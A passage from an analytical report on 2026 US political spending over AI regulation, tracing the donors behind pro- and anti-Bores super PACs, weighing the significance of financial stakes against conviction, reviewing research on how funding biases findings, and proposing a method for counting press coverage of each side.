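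The $450,000 on Bores's side that Bloomberg Government reported on 19 February came from Jobs and Democracy, the Public First network's Democratic super PAC. Two days earlier, the nonprofit Public First Action had given $650,000, according to Citation Needed's database, which doesn't show which super PAC received it. But Transformer records $2.65 million from Public First Action in one of Jobs and Democracy's filings, and the only combination of the listed gifts that adds up to that amount includes the $650,000.

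So the money for the February advertising probably came from Public First Action, which doesn't name its donors, so the money can't be traced further. Anthropic says its own gifts to the nonprofit can't be used for elections. Some of the money may instead have come through the third super PAC, Public First, which sent Jobs and Democracy $740,000 that quarter, according to Axios.

The full record to 30 September gives a similar picture. Transformer and its page on Public First show where the average dollar raised by Jobs and Democracy came from:

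- about 78 cents from Public First Action, including 4 cents that passed through Public First on the way
- about 13 cents from named Anthropic employees, almost all of it through Public First
- about 4 cents from other named donors
- about 5 cents that the list of top donors doesn't cover

| What a voter could learn | Dollar spent against Bores | Dollar spent for Bores |
|---|---|---|
| The committee's main funder | Leading the Future, from 30 January | Public First Action, from mid-April |
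| The original donors | Andreessen, Horowitz, the Brockmans and Conway, from 30 January | Anthropic's chief executive and five other employees, from 15 July; the nonprofit's donors, never |
| Where the trail ends | At the vendor, Lantern | At the nonprofit, Public First Action |

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave Public First $1 million on 4 May. Four Anthropic employees gave another $2.1 million between 8 and 11 June, and on 12 June Public First sent $2 million to Jobs and Democracy. Public First (2026) reported the whole quarter at once on 15 July, 22 days after the 23 June primary and too late to inform voters. The public learned of the gifts through stories such as the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC*.

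Jobs and Democracy PAC filed a report just before the primary, but it covered only the period to 3 June, as the committee's *Response to Request for Additional Information* (2026) confirms. FEC staff questioned the committee about that report on 1 July, and it replied on 5 August. Such questions are routine and are not a finding of wrongdoing.

The safety side looks more open about its vendors. In an Ohio race, Jobs and Democracy PAC (2026) reported paying the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette $18,000 to produce an advertisement and $57,720 to place it online. But this one filing doesn't show how the committee handled its New York vendors, and Bryson Gillette may have used subcontractors too.

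Public First Action may also buy advertisements itself. The FEC's *Public First Action Inc* lists it as a filer of electioneering communications, broadcast advertisements that name a federal candidate shortly before an election, but the listing wouldn't reveal the nonprofit's general donors.

The two databases give different totals for Bores. Citation Needed gives $13.2 million, the same as earlier press counts, and Transformer gives $15.03 million in a count updated on 1 December. The higher figure fits the filings better, because Jobs and Democracy reported spending about $20 million in all and Citation Needed's figures account for only $16 million of it.

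### Financial interest and conviction

The usual argument for scrutinising companies more than foundations is that companies have money at stake. If a safety law would cost a company $100 million a year, it has a financial reason to spend $50 million to defeat it, whether or not the law is good, while a foundation that pays for a congressional fellow earns nothing when a bill passes. Companies also know things that legislators don't, such as the results of their own safety tests, and can release only the ones that help their case.

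But a company that spends for profit also has a reason to stop. Greg Brockman stopped giving once he thought Leading the Future had become a distraction for OpenAI's staff. Someone who believes AI could kill everyone has no obvious reason to stop, and a defeat may persuade them to give more. Conviction can also narrow the advice legislators hear, which is what critics of the Horizon fellows worried about.

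The fight over California's SB 1047 partly supports both arguments. Andreessen Horowitz had money at stake, and it exaggerated the bill's safety standard and its reach over small companies. Senator Wiener had no investment to protect, yet he overstated developers' liability under existing law. The firm made more errors, and most of them favored its investments. One bill is a small sample, though, and Wiener had his own reasons to want it to pass.

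How much a financial stake should matter depends on the purpose of the scrutiny. If a reporter wants to know whether advice is biased, a stake is a good reason to check the advice more closely. If voters want to know who is trying to influence them, the donor's motive makes no difference to what they should be told, because an anonymous $1 million leaves them equally uninformed whether it comes from an idealist or an investor.

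Transformer argued for equal disclosure in April 2026, although its own funders support AI safety work. It noted that Public First Action was then the only AI-related nonprofit of its kind passing money to super PACs. It accepted that a secret donor is far less dangerous than a secretly dangerous AI model, but said transparency lets the public check on both.

Donors on the safety side have a reason to prefer privacy. OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticised it, partly to find out who was funding them. But the same reason would equally justify privacy for donors on the other side. The Brockmans' gifts led to protests and a campaign to cancel ChatGPT, and nobody on the safety side has suggested they should have been allowed to give anonymously to a super PAC.

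Leading the Future's openness also has limits. Transformer notes that Perplexity, as a government contractor, cannot legally give to super PACs, and that its $100,000 came from Perplex AI, a technically separate entity. Dream NYC, a super PAC that supported Bores, received $790,000 from Anthropic employees, by Transformer's count. Transformer also reports that a government accountability group thought the PAC's ties to his campaign were close enough to suggest possible illegal coordination. Investigators applying an equal standard would follow up both cases.

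### A fight between two AI companies?

Some observers see little difference between the sides. White told WUWM that the antagonism "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic". Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group that supports AI regulation* (2026) described Anthropic's second gift as the AI sector's latest attempt to gain influence in Washington. The Campaign Legal Center objects to both companies' money. It wants changes that don't depend on which company is right about AI: better disclosure, stricter rules to keep super PACs independent of candidates, and eventually an end to unlimited spending.

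This view explains some of the money well. On top of Anthropic's $40 million, its employees and executives gave at least $5 million to political committees and candidates, according to Transformer. Many of them have salaries or shares that depend on the company, so they aren't disinterested.

It works less well for the rest. At least half of the money Public First Action announced came from donors other than Anthropic. Axios reports that the group's organisers attributed a surge in donations to a backlash against Leading the Future's attacks on candidates who favour regulation. The organisers had an interest in saying so, and outsiders can't check because the donors are anonymous.

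Individual donors also don't always side with their employers. Kate Woolverton of Google DeepMind gave Public First $250,000, and Dillon Bowen of OpenAI gave it $5,000, according to Transformer. Todor Markov of Meta's AI laboratory gave Jobs and Democracy $50,000. Bowen's money went to opponents of the side that OpenAI's president funded. These gifts are small next to the Brockmans' $25 million, but they suggest that there is disagreement within the companies as well as between them.

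Databases sometimes overstate the role of corporate money in this fight. Citation Needed says Public First's network is funded chiefly by Anthropic, and an anonymous website, *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, says the company's $20 million flowed through the nonprofit. Neither mentions that Anthropic barred the use of its gifts for elections. Among the super PACs' named donors, the Anthropic money came from employees.

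Anthropic's stake is also harder to calculate than its rivals'. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Gives $40 Million to AI Regulation Group* (2026), drawing on The Wall Street Journal, reports that the July gift could reignite Anthropic's feud with the White House. The government had already briefly shut down two of the company's models over security concerns, and the military had labelled the company a security risk. A company thinking only of next year's revenue might have kept quiet, but one planning further ahead might accept a bad year with this administration in return for rules that suited it for a decade.

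None of this settles who is right about AI safety laws, because an argument's truth doesn't depend on why someone paid for it. Andreessen Horowitz's lawyer had an obvious interest in the debate over SB 1047, but he was correct that the bill could cover companies that fine-tuned large models on smaller budgets. Leading the Future says it paid $27,440 in legal fees in late 2025 to Wiley Rein, a law firm that published a summary of New York's RAISE Act. That payment is a reason to check the summary against the statute, which would show whether the summary is accurate whatever the firm's motives.

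A source's motive matters more when outsiders can't easily check its claims. A developer's forecast of compliance costs depends on private accounts, and a safety researcher's estimate of the chance of catastrophe depends heavily on judgement. In both cases readers have to decide how far to trust the source, so they need to know who funded the work.

### What research on funding can show

The best evidence that funding shifts conclusions comes from medicine. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a Cochrane review updated by Andreas Lundh and colleagues in 2017, covered 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Company-sponsored studies were 27 per cent more likely to report that the product worked and 34 per cent more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion.

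The company-sponsored studies did no worse on most standard quality checks, and they were better at keeping participants and doctors from knowing who received which treatment. The bias therefore probably came from decisions that these checks miss, such as which rival treatment to compare against or which results to publish.

This finding applies best to work that a funder pays for and presents as neutral research, such as an estimate of what a law would cost start-ups. It is of little use in judging a super PAC's attack advertisement, which isn't presented as neutral. The review also compared companies with all other sponsors, so it can't show whether a foundation with strong beliefs influences research more or less than a company does. A safety group's estimate of AI risk deserves the same questions about choices and omissions, but the 27 per cent figure shouldn't be applied to it.

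Research on AI policy is much thinner. For a 2024 paper, *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts about how the industry might capture regulation. Fifteen described companies setting the agenda, 13 described advocacy, 10 described influence over academics and seven described influence over the media. The interviews are useful as a list of what to look for, but they can't show how often these methods work. People who worry about capture may also be more willing to discuss it.

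Foundations can also use most of these methods. Paying for fellows in Congress can shape the agenda, and paying for AI reporters can shape coverage. The paper covers companies, so it provides no evidence on whether philanthropists are better or worse at this.

An experiment published in 2016 by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman comes closer to measuring an effect on politicians. They worked with an advocacy group that asked 191 congressional offices for meetings and told some of them, chosen at random, that the people attending were donors. Members of Congress and their senior staff were more than three times as likely to attend if their office had been told this.

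The closest parallel in AI politics is a direct gift to a candidate, such as the $263,000 that, according to Transformer, Anthropic employees gave to Bores's campaign. A politician would presumably notice a multimillion-dollar advertising campaign too, but the experiment didn't test that. It measured access, not votes. The offices heard only that the visitors were donors, so the experiment gives no reason to think that donations made for idealistic reasons buy less access than those made for commercial ones.

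### How to count the coverage

Both sides complain about the press, but neither has backed its complaints with a count of stories, so whether reporters have covered one side more heavily is still a matter of impression. OpenAI's objection to an NBC News article was about one reporter's funding. Transformer and Citation Needed count dollars rather than articles.

A fair count would need a fixed list of outlets with different audiences and politics. The New York Times, The Washington Post, The Wall Street Journal, Politico, Axios, Bloomberg, Reuters, the Associated Press, Fox News and The Guardian would be a reasonable start. Articles from Transformer and other outlets whose funders are involved in the dispute should have a separate total. A syndicated article should count once, however many sites republish it.

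The period studied should run from October 2023, when Politico reported on the Horizon fellows, to the end of November 2026. Researchers should report results separately for the months before and after 15 August 2025, when Leading the Future registered. Combined results would mix a period when only one side had a national campaign organisation with one when both did.

The search terms need to match as well. They would include Leading the Future, Think Big, American Mission, Build American AI and Meta's committees on one side, and Public First, Jobs and Democracy, Defending Our Values, Horizon, and Open Philanthropy under both its names on the other. Searches for Andreessen Horowitz, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic should also require a word such as "lobbying", "donation" or "super PAC", because most articles about these companies are about their business. An article about both sides would count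 for both.

Two readers should then classify each article without seeing each other's answers. They would record whether it named the original donors, explained their financial interest, alleged misconduct and included a reply. A simple count of articles would give a friendly profile of a donor the same weight as an investigation of that donor.

Finally, the count should be adjusted for spending. By Citation Needed's figures, Leading the Future's network spent 1.6 times as much on federal races as Public First's. If the outlets published 100 articles about Public First, equal coverage per dollar would mean 160 about Leading the Future. It would mean about 175 using the totals the networks announced in the first half of 2026, which were over $140 million for Leading the Future and over $80 million for Public First. Foundations need a separate calculation because their grants often cover several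 years and pay for work other than politics.

The adjustment for spending should exclude articles about misconduct. Reporters would be right to cover a fake account on X even though it costs almost nothing to run.
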